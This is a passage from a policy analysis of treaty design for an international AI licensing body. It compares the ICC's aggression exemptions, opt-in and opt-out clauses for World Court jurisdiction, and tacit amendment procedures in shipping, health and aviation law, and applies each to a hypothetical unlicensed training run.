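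The other delegations could perhaps have outvoted them, but most did not want the Court to begin this work with its members divided. Paragraph 2 of the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (2017) therefore adopts the opt-in reading almost word for word from Article 121(5). As a concession to the other side, paragraph 3 reaffirms that the judges are independent. Although paragraph 3 changed nothing, the talks nearly collapsed when France asked to move it into the preamble and Switzerland objected. The parties adopted the text by consensus shortly after midnight, with jurisdiction to begin on July 17, 2018.

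It is doubtful that this resolution binds the judges. ICC Forum's *An Analysis of why the ICC does not have Jurisdiction* supports the opt-in reading but argues that the resolution does not settle the matter by itself. Under the Vienna Convention, judges must take into account a later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. The resolution may not be such an agreement. Consensus means only that nobody blocked the text, and some states repeated their support for the opt-out reading immediately afterwards. Not every party was present, either. Even if the resolution does qualify, lawyers disagree about whether judges must follow such an agreement or only consider it.

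However, the World Court has treated resolutions that states adopt by consensus as relevant to a treaty's meaning, and the ICC's judges would need a strong reason to reject one this explicit. A prosecutor who relied on the opt-out reading would risk losing the case on jurisdiction after years of work. If the judges accept the resolution, the result is what Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, calls an "opt-in-opt-out system".

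### When the Court can act

The table covers cases not referred by the Security Council. A victim state's opt-out makes no difference, because a declaration covers only attacks by the state that made it.

| Attacking state | Victim has ratified | Victim is a party that has not ratified | Victim is a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ratified and not opted out | Yes, on both readings | Only on the opt-out reading | No |
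| Party that has not ratified or opted out | Only on the opt-out reading | No | No |
| Party that has opted out | No | No | No |
| Non-party | No | No | No |

The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) reports that 49 of the 125 parties had ratified the amendments by July 2025, up from 35 at the end of 2017. Timor-Leste and Seychelles were among the latest to ratify, according to *Amendments on the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database. France and the UK have not ratified.

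At least two parties have opted out, and both did so before ratifying. Kenya's *Declaration of non acceptance of jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court* (2015) objects that the definition is ambiguous and open to misuse. Kenya was particularly concerned that a clause on states that let another state attack from their territory would limit its right to ask for foreign military help. Guatemala (2018) opted out the month after the New York meeting. It later explained that its declaration would stand until it completed its domestic ratification process.

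By July 2025, 76 parties had not ratified the aggression amendments, and since 2017 they have had good reason to think they are exempt without a declaration. The small number of opt-outs is therefore weak evidence that most parties are content with the Court's jurisdiction.

In principle, the Court's reach depends heavily on the choice of reading. The 125 parties form 15,500 possible pairs of attacker and victim. With 49 ratifications and two opt-outs by parties that have not ratified, the Court could act in 2,352 of these pairs (15%) on the opt-in reading and 9,702 (63%) on the opt-out reading. This count assumes that San Marino is as likely to attack as France, so it is a poor guide to how many real wars the Court could reach. By July 2025 the prosecutor had not opened any investigation into aggression.

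### The 2025 attempt to remove the exemptions

The Kampala conference had scheduled a review for seven years after the jurisdiction began. Before the review, Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed deleting both the opt-out and the exemption for non-parties. Under their proposal, the Court could act if either the state where the crime took place or the accused's home state had ratified the aggression amendments or accepted jurisdiction by declaration. A non-party's leaders could therefore be prosecuted for attacking a state that had ratified. A group of 37 states supported the effort, including Denmark and Poland, which had taken the opposite side in 2017, and Guatemala, which had opted out.

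The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) records the arguments for applying the same rules to all four crimes. Supporters argued that the opt-out allowed selective justice, and that victims' access to a court should not depend on whether a state had accepted one clause. They also expected the membership to become more fragmented as new states joined the Court without ratifying the amendments.

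Trahan (2025), in *Remarks of Professor Jennifer Trahan*, accused the hesitant states of a double standard and asked whether they wanted to apply the Nuremberg precedent only to Russians. Trahan spoke for the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression, a group of experts.

Opponents and doubters replied that the opt-out was part of a hard-won compromise. Some thought that automatic jurisdiction over states that had not ratified could infringe their sovereignty, and others feared that a divisive vote would damage the Court. Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the UK proposed a rival text that would have postponed the question to a review conference, to be held only after two-thirds of the parties (84 states) had ratified the original amendments. The proposal left the two-thirds fraction in brackets. Reaching it would take 35 more ratifications, or about 19 years at the average pace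 since 2017.

The parties also disagreed about how the change could enter into force. If it counted as a change to the Court's jurisdiction, it would need ratification by seven-eighths of the parties and would then apply to all of them. Some states could then be subject to the new rule without having accepted the definition of the crime. Liechtenstein's draft avoided this by applying the change only to states that accepted it. But this would have left the parties under several different regimes for some time, and supporters of the change wanted to end that kind of fragmentation.

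The three-day session in July 2025 ended without consensus on the amendment. The ICC Assembly of States Parties instead committed to "strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression". It set up a subgroup and scheduled a meeting of at most two days in 2027 to review progress. A special session in 2029 will consider the amendment again.

The United States attended as an observer. Its representative maintained its general opposition to the Court and threatened to use "all appropriate and effective" means against what he called overreach, according to Courthouse News' *ICC punts on shoring up 'crime of aggression' prosecution* (2025).

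### A special tribunal for Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows the effect of the exemption for non-parties. Because Ukraine had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the Court was able to issue a warrant for President Putin for war crimes over the abduction of Ukrainian children. It cannot charge him with aggression for starting the war, because Russia is a non-party. Ukraine ratified the aggression amendments in 2024, but this makes no difference while the exemption stands. A referral by the Security Council would avoid the exemption, but Russia can veto it.

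Ukraine and its allies are therefore building a separate court. On June 25, 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, signed an agreement to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. The tribunal's statute is an annex to the agreement. The tribunal will try the senior leaders most responsible for the war, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation in the governance*.

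A second agreement creates a committee of states to fund and oversee the tribunal, and countries outside Europe can join. In May 2026, 36 states and the EU approved it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine expects Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand to join agreement* lists Australia and Costa Rica among the planned participants, whose number has since risen to 39, including Ukraine and the EU. At least 16 must complete their domestic procedures before the committee can operate. Ukraine became the tenth to do so on November 25, 2026, and the tribunal should begin work in The Hague in 2027, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression*.

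Russia has not consented to the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal presumably relies on the delegation theory, under which Ukraine delegates to it the power to try crimes committed on Ukrainian territory.

France and the UK intend to join the committee, and the UK has already completed its procedures. Both insisted in 2017 that the Court must not try their leaders for aggression without their ratification, so Trahan's charge of a double standard seems fair. They could answer that they were defending their reading of the Rome Statute, which does not govern a new tribunal. Still, a state cannot count on the exemption to protect its leaders, because a coalition may find another way to prosecute them.

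But creating a tribunal is slow and expensive. If it opens in 2027, that will be about five years after the full-scale invasion, and it will have jurisdiction over only one war. The EU has set aside €10 million for the preparations alone. The tribunal will also have no means of arresting anyone inside Russia.

### The test case with a Kampala-style exemption

If the AI treaty copied paragraph 5 of Article 15 bis and extended it to companies, the new body would have no jurisdiction over an unlicensed training run by a non-party's company or on a non-party's territory. In the test case, the company's nationality would no longer be enough to give the body jurisdiction, because the data centre is in B, a non-party. A could still punish the company under its own law, but the body could not act if A did nothing.

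For AI, the territorial half of the exemption works in the opposite direction and creates a perverse incentive. In a war, the crime takes place at least partly in the victim's country, so a non-party gains immunity but loses protection. A training run takes place where the data centre is, so a non-party would give up nothing and could attract data centres from companies that wanted to avoid the treaty. The drafters could remove this incentive by exempting non-parties' companies but not their territory.

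| Company's home state | State with the data centre | Court's ordinary rule | Kampala rule | Exemption only for non-parties' companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Non-party (the test case) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-party | Party | Yes | No | No |
| Party | Party | Yes | Yes, unless the home state has opted out | Yes |
| Non-party | Non-party | Only if part of the run takes place in a party | No | No |

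Neither version of the exemption would work well if the leading AI states stayed outside the treaty. If the company's home state were a non-party, as the United States or China might be, the company could build its data centre in C, a party, and train there without a licence from the body. C could stop the run under its own law, and the treaty could require it to, but the body could not intervene if C let the run continue to keep the investment. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, the exemption would cover most of the companies the body was meant to regulate.

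Parties could also opt out under paragraph 4 at any time before the act, so A could do so the day before its company began a run. A one-year notice period would prevent this unless the company had planned the run that far ahead. The prosecutor's six-month wait for the Security Council would also be too long to stop a 29-day run.

A coalition could respond to an exempt training run by creating a special body afterwards, as Ukraine's allies have done. However, Ukraine can claim territorial jurisdiction because Russia attacked it on its own territory. In the case of the training run, B has territorial jurisdiction and refuses to cooperate, so the coalition would have to base its claim on nationality or effects instead.

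Defenders of such an exemption can argue that there might be no treaty without it, and the Kampala record supports them. If Liechtenstein's estimate is right, half the delegations wanted to exclude non-parties entirely, and the other half could not have reached a two-thirds majority without their votes. The compromise also produced an agreed definition of aggression and a court that can apply it, at least between the states that have ratified. An AI treaty with the same exemption could still set common standards and arrange inspections among its members, and outsiders might have less reason to impose sanctions on it.

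The exemption for outsiders did not persuade the most powerful of them to join. The United States, China and Russia are still non-parties, and they benefit from the exemption without giving anything in return. It instead secured agreement among states that were already members. In an AI treaty, a similar exemption would be worth offering if important states, such as those that host data centres or make chips, would otherwise refuse to join a body that claimed power over American or Chinese companies. If they were willing to join anyway, the exemption would remove most of the body's reach and achieve very little.

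The drafters of an AI treaty should also expect a similar exemption to last. The parties will next consider removing the Kampala exemption in 2029, 19 years after they agreed to it, and the states that benefit from it have little reason to support its removal. An AI treaty could instead give its own exemption an expiry date, so that supporters would need a new agreement to keep it.

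## World Court clauses: the same choice offered as opt-in and as opt-out

The 2017 dispute over aggression showed that France and the UK cared about the default, but one case can't show how much states in general care about defaults. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), or World Court, provides better evidence because treaties have offered states the same choice about its jurisdiction in several forms. The ICJ also sits in The Hague, but it hears disputes between states and cannot try individuals or companies.

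Every UN member is a party to the Court's Statute, but that alone does not allow another state to sue it. The state must also consent, either to a particular case or in advance to a whole class of cases. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, count 150 cases between 1946 and December 2019. In 111 of them, one state relied on advance consent to sue another.

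### The forms of advance consent

Article 36(2) of the Statute lets a state declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. The declaration applies only between states that have made one, so a state that gains the right to sue can also be sued. This opt-in was a compromise between smaller countries, which wanted jurisdiction over every party to the Statute, and the great powers, which did not. By December 2019, 73 of the UN's 193 members (38%) had a declaration in force, many of them with long lists of excluded subjects. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has one.

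States can also consent through a treaty on a particular subject, usually only for disputes about that treaty. Negotiators have offered this choice in three forms:

- An optional protocol is a short separate treaty that a party to the main treaty may also join. The Vienna Conventions on diplomatic relations (1961) and consular relations (1963) each have one.
- An opt-in clause sits inside the main treaty, and a party accepts it by a declaration at any time. The Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) has such a clause.
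- An opt-out clause gives the Court jurisdiction over every party except those that exclude it by a reservation when they join. The Convention against Torture (1984) uses this form.

A clause that does not mention reservations works much like an opt-out clause. The Genocide Convention of 1948 has such a clause, and in 2006 the ICJ upheld Rwanda's reservation to it because it did not affect Rwanda's other duties. Drafters who want no exceptions therefore have to prohibit reservations, as the Rome Statute does. Among the 239 treaties that Vermeer and Akande surveyed, the last to give the ICJ jurisdiction with reservations prohibited dates from 1961.

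### Galbraith's comparison

*Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) compared how often states accept the Court's jurisdiction under opt-in and opt-out clauses in multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. On average, about 80% of parties accepted jurisdiction by leaving an opt-out clause in place, while only about 5% accepted it under an opt-in clause. Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* reports that only the Netherlands had opted in under the 1992 UN climate convention.

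States accept optional protocols at rates between those for opt-in and opt-out clauses. The diplomatic protocol had 70 parties in 2019 and the consular protocol had 52, each roughly a third of the states in the main convention. Galbraith found that states also join optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they accept opt-in clauses. For example, to accept complaints from individuals, a state makes a declaration under the torture convention but joins a protocol under the women's rights convention. Both routes require a separate act, so a government that weighed only the advantages and disadvantages should treat them much alike.

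| Form | What a state does to accept | How many accept | How it takes consent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General declaration | Files a declaration | 73 of 193 UN members | By notice, often with immediate effect |
| Optional protocol | Joins a second treaty | Roughly a third of parties, in the two Vienna examples | Leaves the protocol and keeps the main treaty |
| Opt-in clause | Files a declaration | About 5% of parties | Withdraws the declaration, sometimes after a notice period |
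| Opt-out clause | Nothing | About 80% of parties | Usually has to leave the whole treaty |

If these figures measured only the effect of the default, 5% of states would accept the Court's jurisdiction under either kind of clause, 20% would refuse it under either, and the other 75% would follow the treaty's default. Galbraith concludes that framing matters "powerfully" and that rational choice theory, which assumes governments choose what best serves their interests, cannot explain the pattern. Behavioural economics offers another explanation, since experiments show that people tend to keep the option they already have. According to Hyvarinen, Galbraith advises negotiators who want a robust treaty to avoid opt-in clauses, use opt-out clauses or ordinary reservations instead, and use optional protocols only if those fail.

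### How much of the gap the default explains

The main problem with a causal reading is that negotiators do not choose clauses at random. They may use an opt-out clause where most states already accept the Court's jurisdiction and an opt-in clause where most do not.

In a later survey, Vermeer and Akande found that the choice between opt-in and opt-out closely follows the treaty's subject. Environmental treaties since 1985 have offered an opt-in clause at most. Of 12 treaties on terrorism, corruption and similar crimes concluded between 1989 and 2005, 10 have an opt-out clause. States have reasons to treat these subjects differently. The crime treaties mostly target private criminals, so a government may not expect to be sued under them. Environmental damage is often spread across many countries and hard to prove, and environmental treaties usually have their own compliance committees.

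Negotiators may also choose a default because they know its effect. In a 2015 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, law professor Tomer Broude called Galbraith's study excellent but asked whether negotiators understand the "choice architecture" they are designing. If they do, the form of a clause partly reflects how much jurisdiction they already wanted.

The human rights comparison avoids much of this problem because the treaties share a subject. But states must opt in under both optional protocols and opt-in clauses, so the comparison shows that the form of the opt-in matters without showing how much the default matters.

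A state that has made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over most legal disputes seems unlikely to object to it over a single pollution treaty. Western European states are the most likely to have made such declarations. Yet of the 34 parties to a 1998 protocol on heavy metals in the air, only Austria, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands and Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction under its opt-in clause. Inertia could explain this, but states with general declarations can often sue each other already, so they may have seen no need to opt in.

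Even if the form of the clause does affect whether states accept the Court's jurisdiction, the cause may be rational calculation rather than psychological bias. A reservation is a public refusal that other governments may take as a sign of distrust or bad faith, whereas hardly anyone notices when a state never files a declaration. A state also normally has to opt out when it joins, but it can opt in at any time and so can put off the decision indefinitely.

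Findings about individuals may not apply to states at all. Broude takes up this objection in *Behavioral International Law* (2015) and proposes studying small groups and individual officials as well as whole states. A foreign ministry with many lawyers might correct one official's bias, or it might add inertia, because someone has to draft a declaration and several departments often have to approve it.

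So the default probably has some effect, but 75 percentage points is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of it. Whatever the cause, the practical difference is large. No state has brought a case to the ICJ through an opt-in clause inside a treaty, while several cases have come through optional protocols.

### Taking consent back when a case is coming

A high acceptance rate matters less if states can withdraw as soon as they expect to be sued. Of the 73 general declarations, 41 allow the state to end them immediately by notifying the UN Secretary-General. Another 16 require advance notice, generally six months. Immediate termination is more common in recent declarations, with 21 of the 25 made since 2000 allowing it.

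In its 1946 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, the United States promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. In April 1984 it expected Nicaragua to sue over US support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, so it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case three days later. The Court ruled that the United States was still bound by the six-month notice period.

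The United States also argued that it could withdraw at once because Nicaragua's declaration had no notice period. The Court rejected this argument, holding that reciprocity applies to which disputes a state accepts, not to how long its acceptance lasts. It also held that a state whose declaration has no rule on termination must still give reasonable notice. The United States ended its declaration altogether in 1985, so the notice period preserved the Court's jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case but not over later ones.

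Australia had kept the right to leave immediately. In March 2002, two months before East Timor became independent as Timor-Leste, Australia replaced its 1975 declaration with one that excluded disputes over sea boundaries. It did so partly to stop the new state from bringing a case over their boundary, which affected valuable oil and gas fields. Australia had used the same method in 1954 to avoid a Japanese case about pearl fishing.

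The Court generally accepts such exclusions even when a state's motive is to avoid losing. In 1994, Canada excluded disputes over its fishing enforcement in the northwest Atlantic, and it then seized a Spanish vessel there. When Spain sued, the Court ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction and that a state may make a reservation because it doubts the legality of its own conduct. Under its declaration, published in a Dutch government treaty database, Canada may also add reservations with immediate effect.

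Easy exit can also discourage negotiation, because a state with a grievance may rush to file a case before its opponent withdraws. Lawyers call this the "race to The Hague".

Leaving an optional protocol takes a little more effort, but a state gives up much less than it would by leaving the main treaty. In 2004 the ICJ ruled, in a case brought by Mexico, that the United States had broken the consular convention by failing to tell 51 Mexicans, all sentenced to death, promptly that they could contact their consulate. The United States withdrew from the consular protocol in March 2005 but remained in the convention. It kept the convention's protection for Americans arrested abroad but lost the right to sue under the protocol, which it had used against Iran after the seizure of the US embassy in 1979.

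An opt-out clause is harder to escape than an opt-in clause, because a state that joined without a reservation usually has to leave the whole treaty to avoid the court's jurisdiction. A state that made a reservation can withdraw it at any time, and a handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes a UN campaign to persuade states to do so. Jurisdiction under an opt-out clause therefore tends to grow over time, unless states leave the treaty.

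Notice periods can make withdrawal from a treaty less useful too. After a judgment it disliked, Colombia gave notice in 2012 that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty on settling disputes. Nicaragua sued Colombia again during the one-year notice period, and the Court accepted jurisdiction.

### Whether defaults would work for an AI body

The treaties in Galbraith's study deal with subjects such as pollution, torture and drug trafficking, so applying these results to AI requires inference. One difference is that some parties to an AI treaty would matter much more than others, whereas Galbraith's averages give every state the same weight. If two of a treaty's 100 parties opted out, its acceptance rate would be 98%. But if those two hosted 90% of large training runs, the body would have jurisdiction over only 10% of them.

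The United States and China, the two most important states, are also among the least likely to follow a default. Both almost always exclude the ICJ's jurisdiction when a treaty allows it, and a Chinese foreign ministry representative has described China's practice as a policy without exceptions. In the US, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so an opt-out clause is unlikely to go unnoticed. India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore also nearly always opt out.

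Close scrutiny would make states less likely to accept a default through inertia, but refusing would still harm them diplomatically. France and the UK studied the aggression rules closely and still cared about who had to opt out. An opt-out default might therefore help most with states that have no fixed policy on international courts, such as some smaller countries that host data centres or supply chip parts.

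Negotiators might not offer an opt-in or an opt-out clause, though. None of the disarmament treaties in Vermeer and Akande's survey gives the ICJ jurisdiction without the consent of both sides to the dispute, even through an opt-in clause. They often rely on reporting and inspections instead. If governments treated frontier AI as a matter of national security, they would probably do the same, and the default that mattered would be whether states had to opt in to inspections or opt out of them.

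### The test case with a World Court clause

Neither form would give the ICJ jurisdiction over B in the test case, because a clause in the AI treaty binds only parties. The choice between them is also unlikely to decide whether B joins, since B could join and still avoid the court's jurisdiction, either by not opting in or by making a reservation to an opt-out clause. Jurisdiction that B could not refuse would be a stronger reason to stay out. But if B's real objection is that licensing would drive away data centres, changing the court clause won't persuade it to join.

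If B had joined anyway and behaved like the average party in Galbraith's study, the chance that it accepted the Court's jurisdiction would be about 80% with an opt-out clause and 5% with an opt-in clause. The true difference would probably be smaller, since a state that profits from unlicensed training has a reason to read the clause carefully. If B accepted, any of A, C or D that had also accepted the Court's jurisdiction could sue B there for allowing the run, but could not sue the company.

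The usual modern clause would also be too slow for the 29-day training run. It requires the states to negotiate and then spend up to six months trying to arrange arbitration before either can go to the Court. An AI treaty could drop these steps, as the Genocide Convention does, and the Court can issue binding interim orders before it decides a case. In 1999, the Court took one day to order the United States to try to prevent the execution of a German citizen, but Arizona executed him anyway.

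If B had accepted the court's jurisdiction by filing an opt-in declaration with no notice period, it could cancel the declaration on the day the run began, as long as nobody had sued yet. If it had joined a treaty with an opt-out clause and made no reservation, it would have to leave the whole treaty to end the court's jurisdiction, and any notice period longer than 29 days would keep it bound until the run was over.

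## Shipping and health rules: members are bound unless they object

An international AI body would have to lower its compute threshold often to keep pace with better algorithms and training data. Governments have long had a similar problem with rules on ships, aircraft and diseases. In all three fields they agreed that a rule change can bind a member that does nothing.

### How fast a compute threshold ages

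Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, but from the falling price of running open models, not from training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that used the least compute yet to reach each level of capability. MIRI, where Barnett also works, favours halting frontier development.

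Suppose a treaty requires a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model by the time a new threshold took effect.

| Time needed to change the threshold | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 16 months | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²² |
| 24 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
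| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²² | 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

Even at the slowest rate, a threshold that takes five years to amend fails, because by then a developer could match the model with less than half a percent of the original compute, far below the threshold.

The bottom right figure is absurdly low, since one chip in the test case could do that much work in about half a minute, so it is unreasonable to extrapolate the sixtyfold rate for five years. The other long-range figures may be too low as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains are much smaller in small training runs than in large ones. It also attributes most of the measured gain to two changes, so progress may come in jumps that don't match a threshold falling on a fixed schedule.

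The company in the test case, which plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, could also avoid the licence by waiting. Its model would drop below the 10²⁵ threshold after about 25 months at the threefold rate, 12 months at the tenfold rate and 7 months at the sixtyfold rate. A competitive company might not want to wait two years but might well wait seven months.

A lower threshold wouldn't cover every way to gain capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists some that don't need a large training run, such as letting a model compute for longer on each answer, or fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. The parties would need new kinds of rules for these methods, and adopting them would also require the amendment procedure.

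### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

Under the early treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* recounts that the parties adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. Governments had to write a new treaty in 1974 to bring the changes into force.

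The newer treaties use tacit acceptance. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a change to the technical annexes goes through these steps:

1. The IMO circulates the proposed text at least six months before the vote.
2. Its environment committee adopts the text by two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The committee sets a date, at least ten months away, on which the parties will count as having accepted it.
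4. The amendment fails if, before that date, objections come from one-third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party except those that objected.

The safety treaty sets almost the same shares for blocking an amendment, but it gives members two years to object by default, and never less than one. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

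This is better evidence for the power of defaults than Galbraith's comparison of World Court clauses, because the organisation and the subject stayed the same while the default changed. However, the way states treat a default explains only part of the improvement, because under the old rule a government that forgot to reply also held up the change for all the governments that wanted it.

The tonnage test helps states with large ship registries block amendments. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so they would need little help to block one. If an AI treaty weighted objections by computing power instead, the United States could probably block any change alone, since by most estimates it hosts more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Without such a weighting, though, the states with the most to lose might never join.

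Even MARPOL's 16-month minimum would be too slow at the tenfold rate. An AI treaty could use the same steps with much shorter periods. One draft agreement on superintelligence would also allow emergency changes to its thresholds.

### Ships of non-parties in port

The IMO cannot enforce its own treaties. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, is mainly responsible for enforcing them. A shipowner could therefore try to escape a rule by registering the ship in a country that never accepted it.

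Under Article 5 of MARPOL, parties must apply the treaty's requirements to non-parties' ships as far as necessary to ensure that these receive "no more favourable treatment". Inspectors may check any foreign ship that enters a party's port. They normally accept a certificate from another party unless they have clear grounds to doubt it. A non-party can't issue a certificate under the treaty, so inspectors are likely to check its ships more fully. Under the safety treaty, they can also stop a dangerous ship from leaving.

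The rule is compatible with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention because the port state is only using its power over its own territory, and the ship has chosen to come. It works so well because almost every merchant ship has to call at some party's port to earn money.

Port enforcement also makes objections less useful. MARPOL treats a party that has rejected an amendment as a non-party for that amendment, so its ships must still meet the new standard in other parties' ports.

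### The shipping climate rules

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework", which would amend a MARPOL annex to set a fuel standard for large ships and charge those that missed it. The draft came up for adoption that October. The United States threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026).

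The US also pressed for explicit acceptance, which MARPOL lets the committee choose when it adopts an amendment. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, would then have had to accept the framework individually for it to take effect. The committee did not decide the point before October 17, 2025, when members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year.

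The United States could have objected after the framework was adopted, but other parties would still have applied the rules to American ships and to the foreign ships that carry most US trade. The State Department complained that the framework would act as a global carbon tax on shipping and consumers (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Because an objection would not have removed that cost, the US had to stop the framework before adoption, when a simple majority could adjourn the meeting but supporters needed two-thirds to adopt it.

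In March 2026 the US called on the IMO to drop the framework. The committee kept it under consideration at its spring session, where 59 countries backed it as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Fifteen countries had moved towards the framework since October and two had moved away. But its supporters were only 54% of the countries that took a side, well short of two-thirds. The US also counted Liberia and Panama among the states that backed its push to consider alternatives. If the framework had been adopted and both had objected, opponents would have had well over half the tonnage needed to block it.

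By late November several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments fall outside the annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The committee met from November 30 to December 4 but did not vote. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) gives a fuller account.

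Members instead approved an outline for a weaker text, to be negotiated in April 2027. It would start with one set of emissions targets rather than two and let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects rather than pay into a common fund (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

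Tacit acceptance still works for less contested changes. At the same spring session, the committee adopted a zone in the North-East Atlantic with strict limits on sulphur and other pollutants. The zone enters into force on September 1, 2027, 16 months after adoption, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the climate rules would also have entered into force 16 months after adoption.

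So the procedure saves time after adoption, but it cannot produce the two-thirds majority that adoption requires. Governments would probably treat a lower compute threshold more like the carbon price than the sulphur limit if most of the newly covered companies came from one or two powerful states. This could happen even though the threshold, like the sulphur limit, may look like a technical number.

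### Health and aviation: each state may refuse for itself

The International Health Regulations, which require states to detect outbreaks and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO), have a similar default but no collective veto. After the WHO's director-general notifies states that its assembly has adopted an amendment, each state has ten months to reject it or make a reservation. The amendment takes effect for all other states after 12 months, and a late rejection has no effect. In 2022, after the United States proposed a broad package of changes to the regulations, states shortened these periods from 18 and 24 months.

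The first amendments under the shorter periods were a large set that the assembly adopted by consensus on June 1, 2024. They included a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected them on July 18, 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement with the State Department, the US health department (HHS) said that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, that the public had too little say in them, and that they would have bound the US even after it left the WHO. The claim about authority is doubtful, because South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says the amendments give the WHO no new powers, and the WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding.

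In all, eleven states rejected the amendments. Seven of them, including Germany and Canada, said they needed parliamentary approval first, while Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected for political reasons. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, published after Palestine joined in December 2025, counts the amendments as in force for 184 of 197 parties, or 93%. The previous version applied to nine others, and an older one to the remaining four.

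The Pandemic Agreement, which the same assembly adopted in May 2025, binds only the states that ratify it. It has not yet opened for signature because governments are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*. The default can't explain all of this difference, since the agreement covers more contentious subjects.

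For AI, 93% could still be a poor result, because a lower compute threshold does little if the few states that host large training runs reject it. A health rule, by contrast, protects people wherever a government follows it. The health procedure would let the United States or China reject the change without stopping it for the rest, while the shipping procedure might let them block it for everyone.

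Aviation rules bind states even less tightly. The elected council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect after at least three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention then lets any state depart from a standard that it finds impracticable or wants to replace with its own rule. The state doesn't need approval, but it must notify the organisation of the difference, within 60 days if the standard is an amendment. The council then tells the other members.

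| | Shipping (MARPOL) | Health | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the change | Two-thirds of parties voting | The WHO's assembly | Two-thirds of an elected council |
| Time to refuse | At least 10 months | 10 months | 60 days to file a difference from an amendment |
| What blocks it for everyone | One-third of parties or half of world tonnage | Nothing | A majority of member states |
| Shortest time to take effect | 16 months from adoption | 12 months from notification | 3 months |

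States must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots only if the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum international standards. A state that files a difference because it falls below those standards therefore risks having its aircraft turned away. Some proposals for certifying national AI regulators build on this practice. An AI treaty could similarly let A keep a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after the others moved to 10²⁴, if A declared the difference publicly. The other parties would then know which of A's models had escaped review.

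### Whether silence counts as consent

Critics of these procedures say that silence is not consent. An official at a meeting in London or Geneva agrees to a change, and it binds the country unless the government objects in time, possibly without parliament ever voting on it. The United States made a version of this argument in its statement on the health amendments, when it rejected policy made by "unelected global actors". In small countries, a ministry with few lawyers may also miss a deadline without having decided anything.

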